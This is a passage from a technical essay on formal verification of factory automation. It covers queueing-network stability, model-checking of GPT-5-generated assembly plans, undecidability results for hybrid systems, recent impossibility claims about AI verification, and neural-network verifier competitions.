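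Letting parts choose their own machine can also overload a line. *Instability of the Join-the-Shortest-Queue and FCFS Policies in Queueing Systems* shows this at a single station with several different machines and no cyclic material flow. Suppose machine X drills steel parts in one hour and aluminium parts in three, while machine Y does the reverse. Parts arrive in random order, at a rate of 0.8 per hour for each metal. If every part goes to its faster machine, both machines are at 80% load. If each part instead joins the shorter queue, with ties settled by a coin toss, its metal doesn't affect which machine it goes to, so the average job takes two hours. The parts then bring 3.2 hours of work per hour, but the two machines can do only 2. Product agents that considered only queue length would therefore overload the station.

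### Rules that keep the queues bounded

Proofs about interacting machines are still possible. In the two-machine line, reversing the priorities stops the runaway growth. If first steps have priority, they take up 0.1 hours of each machine's time per hour once any backlog of them has cleared. That leaves 0.9 hours for last steps, which need 0.6. The 100 waiting parts that started the runaway growth would be gone after about 200 hours.

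*From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* (Dieker and Shin, 2012) proves a general version of this. Each part carries a count of the steps it has completed, and a machine serves the part with the lowest count. When routes can be arbitrarily long, the machine also serves a part with the highest count on rare, random occasions. Machines need to coordinate only within their own group, which suits a factory with many agents.

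Another approach leaves the machines' own rules in place and adds a supervisor. Kumar and Seidman's supervisor cuts off overly long runs of one part type and keeps a separate priority queue for types with a large backlog. It stabilises any scheduling rule, and each machine can run it locally. In the example, it would prevent B from spending 150 hours on type 1 parts while type 2 parts pile up. Like the physical lock on the assembly station, it works whatever a learned scheduler outputs. Engineers still have to assume that the machine carries out the supervisor's commands and works at its rated speed.

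Some older results also cover broad classes of factories. Perkins and Kumar (1988), in *Stable distributed real-time scheduling of flexible manufacturing/assembly/disassembly systems*, describe a rule that is stable however the machines are connected. Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rosén (2004), in *New Stability Results for Adversarial Queuing*, prove that packet networks are stable under any rule that never leaves a link idle while packets are waiting for it, if the load is below 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of steps in the longest route. This limit leaves much of the capacity unused, since a longest route of 20 steps would keep the load below 5%.

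### What the stability proofs need

The proof by Dieker and Shin shows what engineers have to assume in return for a stronger result:

- Parts arrive at an average rate that the machines can handle. Arrivals of different types may depend on one another.
- Each part's next step follows fixed probabilities, independent of everything else. A product agent that picks its next machine by looking at the queues violates this.
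- Processing times are independent of one another. A worn tool that slows down every job for a week violates this.
- There is unlimited room for waiting parts.
- Every machine follows the rule.

The last condition can be stronger than necessary. In the two-machine line, it is enough for A alone to give priority to first steps. Type 1 parts then reach B at a steady rate, B has time for type 2 parts, and the swapping stops. But the general proof doesn't cover machines that follow different rules, and agents that learn from one another may change their rules after the engineers finish their analysis.

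Engineers don't always need to know the arrival rates. *Asymptotic optimality of maximum pressure policies in stochastic processing networks* (2009) discusses a family of rules that achieve the largest possible throughput and can operate without this information. The total work must still be within the line's capacity. Dieker and Shin point out that many such rules also require central coordination and solving an optimisation problem that becomes hard in large networks.

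Proofs of this kind can also fail to carry over to other sorts of network. Dieker and Shin list max-weight, which favours combinations of jobs with long queues, among the rules that achieve maximum throughput. But *Stability and Instability of the MaxWeight Policy* (2019) proves that max-weight can fail in networks where jobs pass through several stations, even with adequate capacity. No single algorithm can correctly determine whether every new design is stable, because stability is undecidable for some classes of priority network, including those in *On deciding stability of multiclass queueing networks under buffer priority scheduling policies* (2007).

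### Evidence from chip plants and a warehouse

The counterexamples may not be typical of real lines. In *DPPS Scheduling Policies in Semiconductor Wafer Fabs*, Dai and Neuroth simulated four chip plants using industry datasets and found that "first come, first served" was stable in all four. This was a demanding test, because wafers return to the same machines again and again, and each plant had bottlenecks that were busy more than 98% of the time. The theoretical examples depend on particular combinations of routes and step times, which these plants evidently didn't have.

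The "global first in, first out" rule, under which each machine serves the part that has been in the plant longest, did worse, even though theorists had proved that it achieves maximum throughput. It could not handle the workload in the most complex of the four plants, so Dai and Neuroth had to raise the minimum batch size at one group of bottleneck machines from one to three for most kinds of batch. The rule probably failed because a machine that starts a batch with a single lot wastes most of its capacity. This problem cannot arise in a model where machines handle one part at a time.

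Robots that share a floor can interfere with one another more directly. The online supermarket Ocado uses robots to pick groceries at its warehouse in Erith, London. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided on the warehouse grid and a fire broke out. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reports that the fire brigade sent around 100 firefighters. About 800 workers had to leave the building, according to ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire*, although the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Ocado cancelled thousands of orders.

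In Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*, Ocado said only that the collision "appears to have" caused the incident. Eleven days after the fire, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the London Fire Brigade considered the cause unclear at that stage. Whether the collision was emergent depends on why the robots collided. If one of them had a faulty brake or position sensor, checking that robot alone could have found the fault. If all three were following valid instructions that conflicted, only an analysis of their combined movements would have revealed the danger.

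## Exhaustive checking and its limits

A model checker that analyses the combined movements of several robots has to cover their joint states, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots, a problem called state explosion. Suppose each robot is always in one of five states: idle, moving to a part, picking it up, carrying it or placing it. Two robots then have 5² = 25 joint states, four have 625, and ten have 9,765,625.

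These five states leave out the robots' positions. If the model also includes which of 100 floor squares each robot occupies, one robot has 500 states and four robots have 62.5 billion joint states. Adding clocks and queues multiplies the number further. Rules such as the reservation in the two-arm cell make some joint states unreachable, but the number of reachable states usually still grows with every added robot.

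### Checking a language model's assembly plans

Experiments by Lim and colleagues, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5 plans robot assembly, show how quickly the work of checking grows. GPT-5 turns a product description into a list of tasks and notes which tasks must finish before each one may start. An ordinary program compiles this list into an automaton, a model with a finite number of states. Each state records what every robot is doing, and the state changes when a task starts or finishes. Tasks with no stated order may happen in either order or overlap, so even a short list can allow many different runs.

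Each safety rule becomes a second, much smaller automaton. For the rule "the pin must move before the gear", three states are enough: waiting, satisfied and violated. If the pin moves first, the rule automaton goes from waiting to satisfied and stays there. If the gear moves first, it goes to violated. A central controller then searches the plan and the rule together:

1. Put the starting pair (the first state of the plan and the first state of the rule) on a to-do list.
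2. Take a pair off the list and skip it if an earlier step has already examined it.
3. For each event that the plan allows next, find the new state of the plan and the new state of the rule.
4. If the rule is now violated, stop and report the events that led there. Otherwise, add the new pair to the list.
5. If the list is empty, the plan satisfies this rule in every possible run.

A plan can also break a rule by leaving something out, for instance by ending before the pin has moved. So whenever the plan reaches its end, the controller gives the rule automaton an extra, empty step and checks for a violation again. It repeats the whole search for each rule.

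If the controller finds violations, GPT-5 receives the unsafe plan, the broken rule and the events that broke it, along with the available robots and locations. In the example, the obvious repair is to add "move the pin" to the tasks that must finish before the gear moves. GPT-5 has up to five attempts to repair a plan. Lim and colleagues ran twenty trials in each of three scenarios:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
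|---|---|---|---|
| Robots / parts / rules | 2 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 4 / 6 / 4 |
| Rules satisfied, English rules only | 50% | 75.93% | 50% |
| Rules satisfied, with checking and repair | 92.5% | 91.67% | 86.25% |
| Average repair attempts | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| States explored | 170 | 1,378 | 14,618 |
| Checking time | 0.10 s | 1.53 s | 25.46 s |

The baseline figure of 75.93% is odd. Twenty trials with three rules give 60 results, and no whole number of results out of 60 comes to that percentage. It would match 41 out of 54, so two trials may be missing from the baseline.

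The search is exhaustive, but the final plans still break some rules because finding a violation doesn't fix it. A violation can have several possible repairs, and GPT-5 has to interpret the feedback and choose one. Lim and colleagues have not shown that repeated repairs eventually lead to a safe plan.

The percentages also count rules rather than plans, which makes the results look better. In the third scenario, 86.25% of the 80 rule checks passed, so 11 still failed. One plan can break at most four rules, so between 3 and 11 of the twenty final plans were unsafe. The checker can identify these plans, so a factory could stay safe by refusing to run them, though it would lose output.

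The study assumes that the available machines can make the product, so none of the failures come from impossible orders. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that needing an expert to validate every new formal rule limits how well the method scales.

Across the three scenarios, the number of explored states grew about 8-fold and then 11-fold, while the checking time grew 15-fold and then 17-fold. If each further robot multiplied the time by 16, checking a plan for six robots would take almost two hours, and checking one for ten robots more than thirteen years. This is a crude extrapolation, because it rests on only three scenarios and the numbers of parts and rules also increased between them. But even two hours would be too long in matrix production, where plans can change from hour to hour.

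### Ways to check fewer states

Lim and colleagues plan to add symbolic and compositional methods, two established ways to reduce this computation. Symbolic methods store a set of states as a formula instead of a list. For ten robots, the formula "at most one robot is placing a part" covers 3,670,016 of the 9.8 million joint states. The checker works out which states can follow by transforming the formula. Symbolic methods require no further assumptions about the factory, but they save computation only if the formulas stay short. A formula can grow as unwieldy as the list when each robot's state depends on the others' states in irregular ways.

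Symmetry reduces the number of cases to check when robots are interchangeable. The checker can then track only how many robots are in each state, which leaves 1,001 combinations for ten robots with five possible states each. The rule being checked must also treat all robots alike, which excludes rules such as "robot 3 never enters first". Robots that start with identical software stop being interchangeable once each learns from its own work.

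Abstraction merges states that make no difference to the property. If the rule concerns only which robots are placing parts, each robot's other four states can be merged into one, leaving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states. A safety proof for this smaller model applies to the larger one if the smaller model allows every behavior that the larger one allows. The smaller model may also allow behavior that the larger one rules out, such as a robot placing two parts in a row without fetching the second. This can cause false alarms, and engineers then have to split some of the merged states again.

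Compositional methods usually rely on assume-guarantee reasoning, so ten robots require ten small searches, each of which assumes a short description of what the other robots will do. All of the descriptions must be true. They may depend on one another as long as they only specify what a robot will never do. If robot A can violate its description only after robot B has violated its own, and vice versa, then neither can be the first to do so, and both descriptions are true.

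This reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose A guarantees that it will leave the station once B requests it, and B guarantees that it will send the request once A has left. Both guarantees can hold forever while A stays in the station and B never sends the request. The load tests for the two-machine line that overloaded itself had a similar gap, since each machine's test relied on steady deliveries from the other.

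Compositional checking is also awkward for plans that a language model writes, because a new plan can create new dependencies between agents. Checking the agents separately would mean translating these dependencies into conditions for each agent whenever there is a new plan. Lim and colleagues chose a central controller for this reason, but they expect a single controller to become impractical in large plants and suggest dividing the checking among subsystems.

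### How two tanks can store a number

Time, speed and position vary continuously, so a model that includes them has infinitely many states. Regions and formulas can sometimes cover all of these states, but for certain classes of model, no method works every time.

A class of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer every question in it correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Suppose an algorithm *H* always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs *H* on the program's own code, stops if *H* outputs "runs forever", and runs forever if *H* outputs "stops". Either output is wrong, so no such algorithm exists.

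Some machines can simulate a computer closely enough that this problem applies to them too. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies models that combine a finite number of control modes with continuous variables, such as a water tank whose level rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second or falls by 2 to 4, depending on a valve. Its undecidability proofs use a counter machine, a minimal computer with two counters and a fixed list of instructions. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, check for zero, or halt. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, so the counter machine's halting problem is also undecidable.

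Tanks can imitate such a machine using the following construction, which is simpler than theirs. A volume of *x* = 2⁻ⁿ litres of water represents the counter value *n*, so 1 litre is zero, half a litre is one, and an eighth of a litre is three. Each counter needs two tanks, X and Y, one of which is empty.

| Instruction | What the tanks do |
|---|---|
| Add one | Drain X at 1 litre per minute and fill Y at half a litre per minute until X is empty |
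| Subtract one | Drain X at 1 litre per minute and fill Y at 2 litres per minute until X is empty |
| Is the counter zero? | Check whether the tank in use contains exactly 1 litre |

If the counter is at three, X contains an eighth of a litre and takes 7.5 seconds to drain. If the instruction is to add one, Y gains a sixteenth of a litre (2⁻⁴) in that time, so the counter is now at four. Y then holds the counter, and the tanks swap roles for the next instruction. A second pair of tanks stores the other counter, and its valves stay closed while the first pair is working. The control mode records which instruction comes next, and one of the modes is "halt".

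This system reaches the mode "halt" exactly when the counter machine halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a system reaches a given mode would therefore solve the halting problem. If "halt" is the mode in which two robots collide, the algorithm would have to determine whether they ever collide.

### Where the boundary lies

Henzinger and colleagues also identify a class of models for which an algorithm always works. Each variable's rate of change must stay within fixed limits in each mode, as in their water tank. The model must also never compare variables that have different rates, and it must reset a variable whenever its rate limits change. The tanks above violate the reset condition, because Y stops filling but keeps its water.

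Ordinary equipment can also violate the assumption that clocks run continuously. A timer that counts a machine's running hours for maintenance stops when the machine does and later resumes from the same value. Henzinger and colleagues prove that adding one such timer, called a stopwatch, to a model with ordinary clocks is enough to make the reachability problem undecidable.

Whether exhaustive checking is possible can also depend on the number of dimensions. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, in *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, consider a point that moves through regions of space, with a fixed speed and direction in each region. They give an algorithm that decides, in two dimensions, whether the point will get from one given position to another, and prove that no algorithm can do this in general for three or more. In the plane, a path cannot cross itself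 without repeating, which limits where it can go. In three dimensions a path can pass over itself, and *On some relations between dynamical systems and transition systems* (1994) proves that a three-dimensional system of this kind can simulate any computer.

Henzinger and colleagues describe a search that starts with the initial region and repeatedly adds everything reachable in one more step. If the model allows the system to reach a forbidden state, such as a collision, the search finds it after finitely many steps. If the system is safe, the search may stop because there is nothing new to add, but because the problem is undecidable, it may also continue forever. When a search is still running after a week and has found no collision, engineers therefore can't tell whether the system is safe or the search needs more time.

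### Any number of agents, and any network of queues

The number of agents in a factory can change, for example when a company buys more vehicles. For each fixed number of finite-state agents, a model checker can in principle examine every joint state. But Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can determine, for every design, whether a property holds for all numbers of agents.

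Each agent can act as one cell of a computer's memory, so a hall with *n* agents can run any program that needs at most *n* cells. A program that halts uses a finite amount of memory, so some sufficiently large hall will reach the state "halt", while no hall will reach it if the program never halts. Determining whether halls of every size avoid this state would therefore solve the halting problem.

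A queue can store a number even more directly, because its length is already a whole number with no upper limit. Gamarnik and Katz's *On deciding stability of multiclass queueing networks under buffer priority scheduling policies* also uses a counter machine to prove that stability is undecidable for queueing networks with priority rules.

### What undecidability means for one factory

These theorems concern whole classes of systems, so they do not imply that any particular factory is impossible to verify. The question of whether one cell is safe has a single answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. Undecidability applies only when one algorithm must handle infinitely many cases.

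Several examples from earlier sections are easy to analyse even though they belong to undecidable classes. The two-machine line is a network with a priority rule, yet finding out when it is stable took only a little algebra, and the proof for the reservation system covers any number of arms. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify, whereas the systems in the undecidability proofs are built specifically to imitate a computer.

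Another way out is to ask a narrower question. A factory owner may be satisfied if no collision occurs during an eight-hour shift. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011), in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, determine when such a time limit makes the problem decidable:

| What the model allows | No time limit | Fixed time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits change only when the variable is reset, and variables are never compared | Decidable | Decidable |
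| Rate limits change without a reset, but no variable ever decreases | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Rate limits change without a reset, and variables can rise and fall | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Variables can be compared with one another | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A time limit does not always make exhaustive checking possible, because a run can contain any number of steps in a limited time if the steps keep getting shorter. This problem is manageable when variables never decrease. If a variable has to climb from 0 to 1 before each step of a certain kind, and its fastest rate is 2 per minute, then at least half a minute passes between those steps. Three such variables can trigger at most 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 of them in ten minutes. Brihaye and colleagues prove that stretches without these steps can be replaced by stretches of limited length with the same start and end, so only runs up to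 a certain length need to be checked.

Stopwatches belong to this manageable group. Tanks that drain and arms that move back and forth generally do not, unless the model resets their variables at every change of rate. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that even for the group with non-decreasing variables, where the time limit works, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case computing time grows at least exponentially with the size of the model.

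Tolerating small errors is useful in more cases. The tanks can imitate a computer only if the water is measured perfectly. If a full tank is one metre deep, a counter value of 10 corresponds to a depth of about a millimetre, 20 to a micrometre, and 30 to a nanometre, the width of a few atoms. No one could tell 30 from 31 in a real tank, let alone use it to store numbers of unlimited size.

*Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) describes solvers that check safety using a small tolerance δ, such as a millimetre, chosen by an engineer. The solver reports either that the system is safe up to a given number of steps, or that it would become unsafe if the numbers in the model changed by at most δ. For borderline systems both answers are true, and the solver may give either. This is rarely a drawback, since few engineers would want to rely on a cell in which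 a one-millimetre error could cause a collision.

*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that the problem becomes decidable for a very broad class of systems, given such a tolerance and limits on both time and the number of mode changes. This class includes systems with falling variables, for which a time limit alone was not enough. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) needs neither limit. It gives a proof method that can prove every true reachability property that is robust, meaning that small disturbances do not make it false. However, the guarantee that a proof exists does not indicate how long it will take to find.

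Tolerance helps here because it changes the question, allowing solvers to give either answer in borderline cases. The solvers also succeed because they limit time and steps. *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Raskin, 2000) shows that the problems remain undecidable even if a model ignores isolated trajectories and counts only whole bundles of neighbouring ones. Researchers had hoped that a little fuzziness would make the problems decidable, because the traditional proofs encode a computation in a single exact trajectory.

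For factories, state explosion is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. The plans in the assembly study have finitely many states, so checking them is decidable for any number of robots, but checking ten robots might still take years. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) say that reachability proofs are limited to fairly simple or constrained systems because of undecidability. They also mention unrelated difficulties, including the many parameters of neural networks and the need to know a system's dynamics.

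Their alternative is to look for failures by simulation. They start with one simulated environment, change it slightly, and recompute only the affected part of the run. A path-planning algorithm of the kind used for robots guides these changes towards an environment in which the system fails. In tests on a simulated car with a neural-network controller, this worked better than the other methods they tried. As with any simulation, though, the results prove nothing about environments they didn't simulate.

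### Recent impossibility claims about general AI

Several recent papers use similar theorems to argue that advanced AI can't be verified. Here too, a proof that no method can verify every system in a class doesn't show that a particular system can't be verified.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) consider an AI system that judges whether programs always stop, and that may answer "don't know". They call the system accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level only if it can solve every case for which a human has a proof. They prove that no system can be both accurate and trusted and also reason at human level.

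The proof adapts the argument about the halting problem. A program queries the AI system about whether the program itself always stops. If the answer is "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer "yes", so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can conclude from this that the program stops, but the system itself can never give that answer.

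The theorem is valid, but its definition of human level is very demanding, since a system fails it if there is even one case it cannot solve. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The unsolvable program also has to query the system judging it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such self-reference may be plausible in general-purpose systems. In the assembly study, GPT-5 receives the checker's verdicts, but the argument doesn't apply to the finished plan, which is a fixed list of tasks that cannot query the checker.

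They also prove a version with a time limit, which is more relevant to engineering. For any number of steps *T*, they construct a program with a short proof that it does not stop within *T* steps. The time limit makes the question decidable, but an accurate AI system cannot confirm the answer unless it runs for almost *T* steps itself.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a broader claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He uses AGI to mean a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. He starts from Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. So if some programs are safe and others are not, no algorithm can correctly classify every program.

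Gumbau Mezquita also discusses a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to avoid the problem by restricting AI to finite systems that always halt. He accepts that an exhaustive search can then verify any one fixed system, though it might require an enormous amount of computation. He objects that no algorithm can determine whether a property holds across all possible finite configurations. This resembles Apt and Kozen's result and has the same limitation, since a proof can still cover every configuration of a particular design.

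His claim most relevant to factories is about systems that change themselves. He proves that, for certain ways of rewriting programs, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite preserves safety. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified as permanently safe.

The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. The physical lock on the two-arm cell is a counterexample. If the agents revise their schedules every night, the cell's behaviour may never stop changing, yet one proof about the lock covers all future schedules. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such containment sacrifices generality, and it does require that the agents can never alter the lock. Most factories would accept that restriction. He also argues that nobody can renew a certificate before a change takes effect, but his own concession about finite systems implies otherwise.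 If the next version is finite and available in advance, engineers can check it before they install it, at least when the search is feasible.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the information in a record by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. This complexity is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for a million coin tosses. Hasan considers records that contain an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must obey. He proves that for any fixed proof system there is a threshold *n* such that the system can never prove that a record both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than *n*.

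If the system could prove such a statement for a very large *n*, a small program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this form and print the record it mentions. That program would be a short description of the record, which contradicts the statement that the record has no short description.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. But the obstacle is proving that a record is complex, and a safety engineer only needs to prove that it complies. Suppose a policy limits speed to half a metre per second, and a record contains a commanded speed and a camera image with millions of irregular pixels. The image makes the record highly complex, but a verifier can correctly check every record just by comparing the commanded speed with the limit.

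Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, which a small program can check. This design is sensible, but it also relies on a fixed proof system to certify complex records, and his conclusion would mean that such a system cannot certify some of them.

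## What can be proved about components that learn

A neural network that has finished training performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons and then stops, so the theorems that limit verification of programs that may run forever do not rule out verifying it. Verification is difficult because there are so many cases to check and, for networks that interpret camera images, because there is no precise statement to prove. If the network keeps learning in the factory, a proof about an earlier version may no longer apply.

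### Proofs about a frozen network

The usual property consists of a set of inputs *X* and a set of permitted outputs *Y*. A network *N* has the property if

*N*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*

For a network that sets a robot arm's speed, *X* might contain all sensor readings that place a person less than a metre away, and *Y* all speeds below 0.25 metres per second.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we knew for every unit whether its sum was positive, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and checking the property would be easy. But *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns of positive and non-positive sums, which is about 10³⁰ for a tiny network of 100 units.

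Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known method is always quick at finding one or showing that none exists. The difficulty arises because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) equals 1 exactly when *a* or *b* is 1, and 1 − *a* means "not *a*". A network can therefore encode any logic puzzle, with a few extra units to exclude fractions, so that its output can be 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

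Like the undecidability theorems, this result is about the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. But Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the methods still cannot handle the very large networks in many real applications.

### Bounds instead of cases

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by calculating with ranges. Suppose a network's input *x* lies between −1 and 1, two units both compute ReLU(*x*), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity, so it gives a range of 0 to 1 for each unit and −1 to 1 for the output. The output range is correct but very loose, because the calculation ignores that both units have the same input.

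Linear bounds keep some of this information. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above the line (*x* + 1)/2 and never below the line *x*/2. The difference between the two units is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 1/2 and at least −1/2, which halves the range. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, and good verifiers search for the slope that gives the tightest result.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. For *x* ≥ 0 both units output *x*, and for *x* ≤ 0 both output 0, so the difference is 0 in each case. Two cases are enough here, although two units could have four activation patterns. This procedure, called branch and bound, repeats the bounding and splitting until the bounds prove the property or the verifier finds a counterexample. It saves a lot of work when a few splits are enough, but a hard property can require an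 enormous number.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

Researchers in the field measure progress through an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 questions about 467 networks. For each question, a tool had to prove that a property holds or find an input that violates it, within a time limit that averaged just over two minutes.

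The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on some of the benchmarks:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Helps aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
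| Classifies images, using a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognises indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifies images (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% is slightly inflated because almost a third of the questions concern the sentence classifier, which has only 4,000 parameters (weights and similar fitted numbers). Without it, the winner's share falls to 91%. The competitors also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of one set of 60 questions that the proposer had weighted towards hard cases.

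The difficulty of verification depends on the type of network and the size of the input set *X*, not just the size of the network. The winner settled all 18 questions about a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 open for transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

Splitting into cases seems worth the effort. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982, although it also ran without a graphics processor.

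The competition also shows why the list of assumptions should include the correctness of the proof software. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported that the property held for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other tool. This could be a real advance or a bug. ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the organisers accept a report that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the long term, they want tools to supply proofs that other software can check.

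Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later, the track had grown to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks.

### When the network steers a machine

Most of these questions concern a single calculation by the network. But a network that controls a machine works in a closed loop, reading the machine's state, choosing an action, and then reading the resulting state. A proof has to follow the whole set of possible states through every step, and any overestimate of that set at one step carries over to the next.

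Suppose an arm starts within 1 centimetre of its target, and at each step a network moves it half of the remaining distance. If *x* is the arm's position relative to the target, the new position is *x* − 0.5*x*, and after ten steps the arm is within about a hundredth of a millimetre of the target. Interval arithmetic, as with the two identical units, ignores how the correction depends on the position. It combines a position between −1 and 1 with a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so the computed range for the new position is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, that range extends about 58 centimetres in both directions.

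Specialised tools track such dependencies with more complicated shapes than intervals. Sasaki and colleagues tested four of these tools on 12 control tasks, such as flying a quadrotor or balancing a pole on a cart. One of the tools, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, attempted 23 variants of the tasks. It proved 14, refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. Proving that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there took 33 seconds.

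In one open case, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds while docking. The simulated runs looked stable, but the region CORA computed grew so fast that CORA could prove nothing. CORA managed the pole-balancing task only after shrinking the range of starting values to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original starting region.

The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. In another task, a robot had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with standard training, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of individual states.

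These are short runs in simple surroundings. In the cruise-control task, the car ahead brakes in one prescribed way and the proof covers the next five seconds. The longest task lasts 40 seconds, which is 1/720 of an eight-hour shift.

Engineers can get around the time limit by finding a region that the machine never leaves. If every state in the region leads to a state that is also in the region one step later, a machine that starts inside stays inside forever. The earlier proof that at most one arm has clearance worked the same way. Ladner and colleagues include 12 questions of this kind, about systems with two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Finding a suitable region is the hard part, and it gets harder as machines and agents add variables.

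None of the 12 control tasks involves two learned controllers that respond to each other. The aircraft task comes closest, but one of its two aircraft keeps to a fixed course. Two quadrotors that responded to each other would have 24 state variables instead of 12, and any looseness in the bounds for one would loosen the bounds for the other. Until 2026, the competition's standard language for writing properties did not support several networks in one property. Assume-guarantee reasoning is probably still the most realistic approach for a hall full of learned controllers.

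### No formula for "a hand is in the picture"

To prove that a camera system detects hands, engineers must first define the set of all images that contain a hand. Nobody knows how to write this set as a formula. A hand can be gloved, half hidden or blurred, and the only practical test is to show the image to a person or another network. Seshia and colleagues raised this problem for networks that distinguish people from other objects. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale and the limited range of expressible properties as challenges.

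Researchers commonly prove something narrower, called local robustness. They choose a photograph that the network classifies correctly and prove that its answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A typical limit is 2 brightness levels out of 255, or less than 1%. This makes *X* precise but small. The proof covers slight noise in that photograph, but not a hand in a different position or a gloved hand.

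Wider limits are costly. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, with training designed to make them robust:

| Permitted change per pixel | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 levels out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The network that has to tolerate the larger changes is wrong on more than four photographs in ten, even without any disturbance.

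Some proofs cover physical changes, such as a camera moving. The indoor-object benchmark includes every image a camera could take if it moved or turned slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 questions, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera mounted near a working robot could easily shake more than that.

A generator can cover more varied images. In another competition benchmark, a network turns a distance and a few random numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at that distance, then passes the image to a second network. Engineers can then define *X* by a range of distances instead of a set of pixels. The winner settled 20 of the 21 questions. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, so applying it to a real camera means assuming that real images resemble generated ones.

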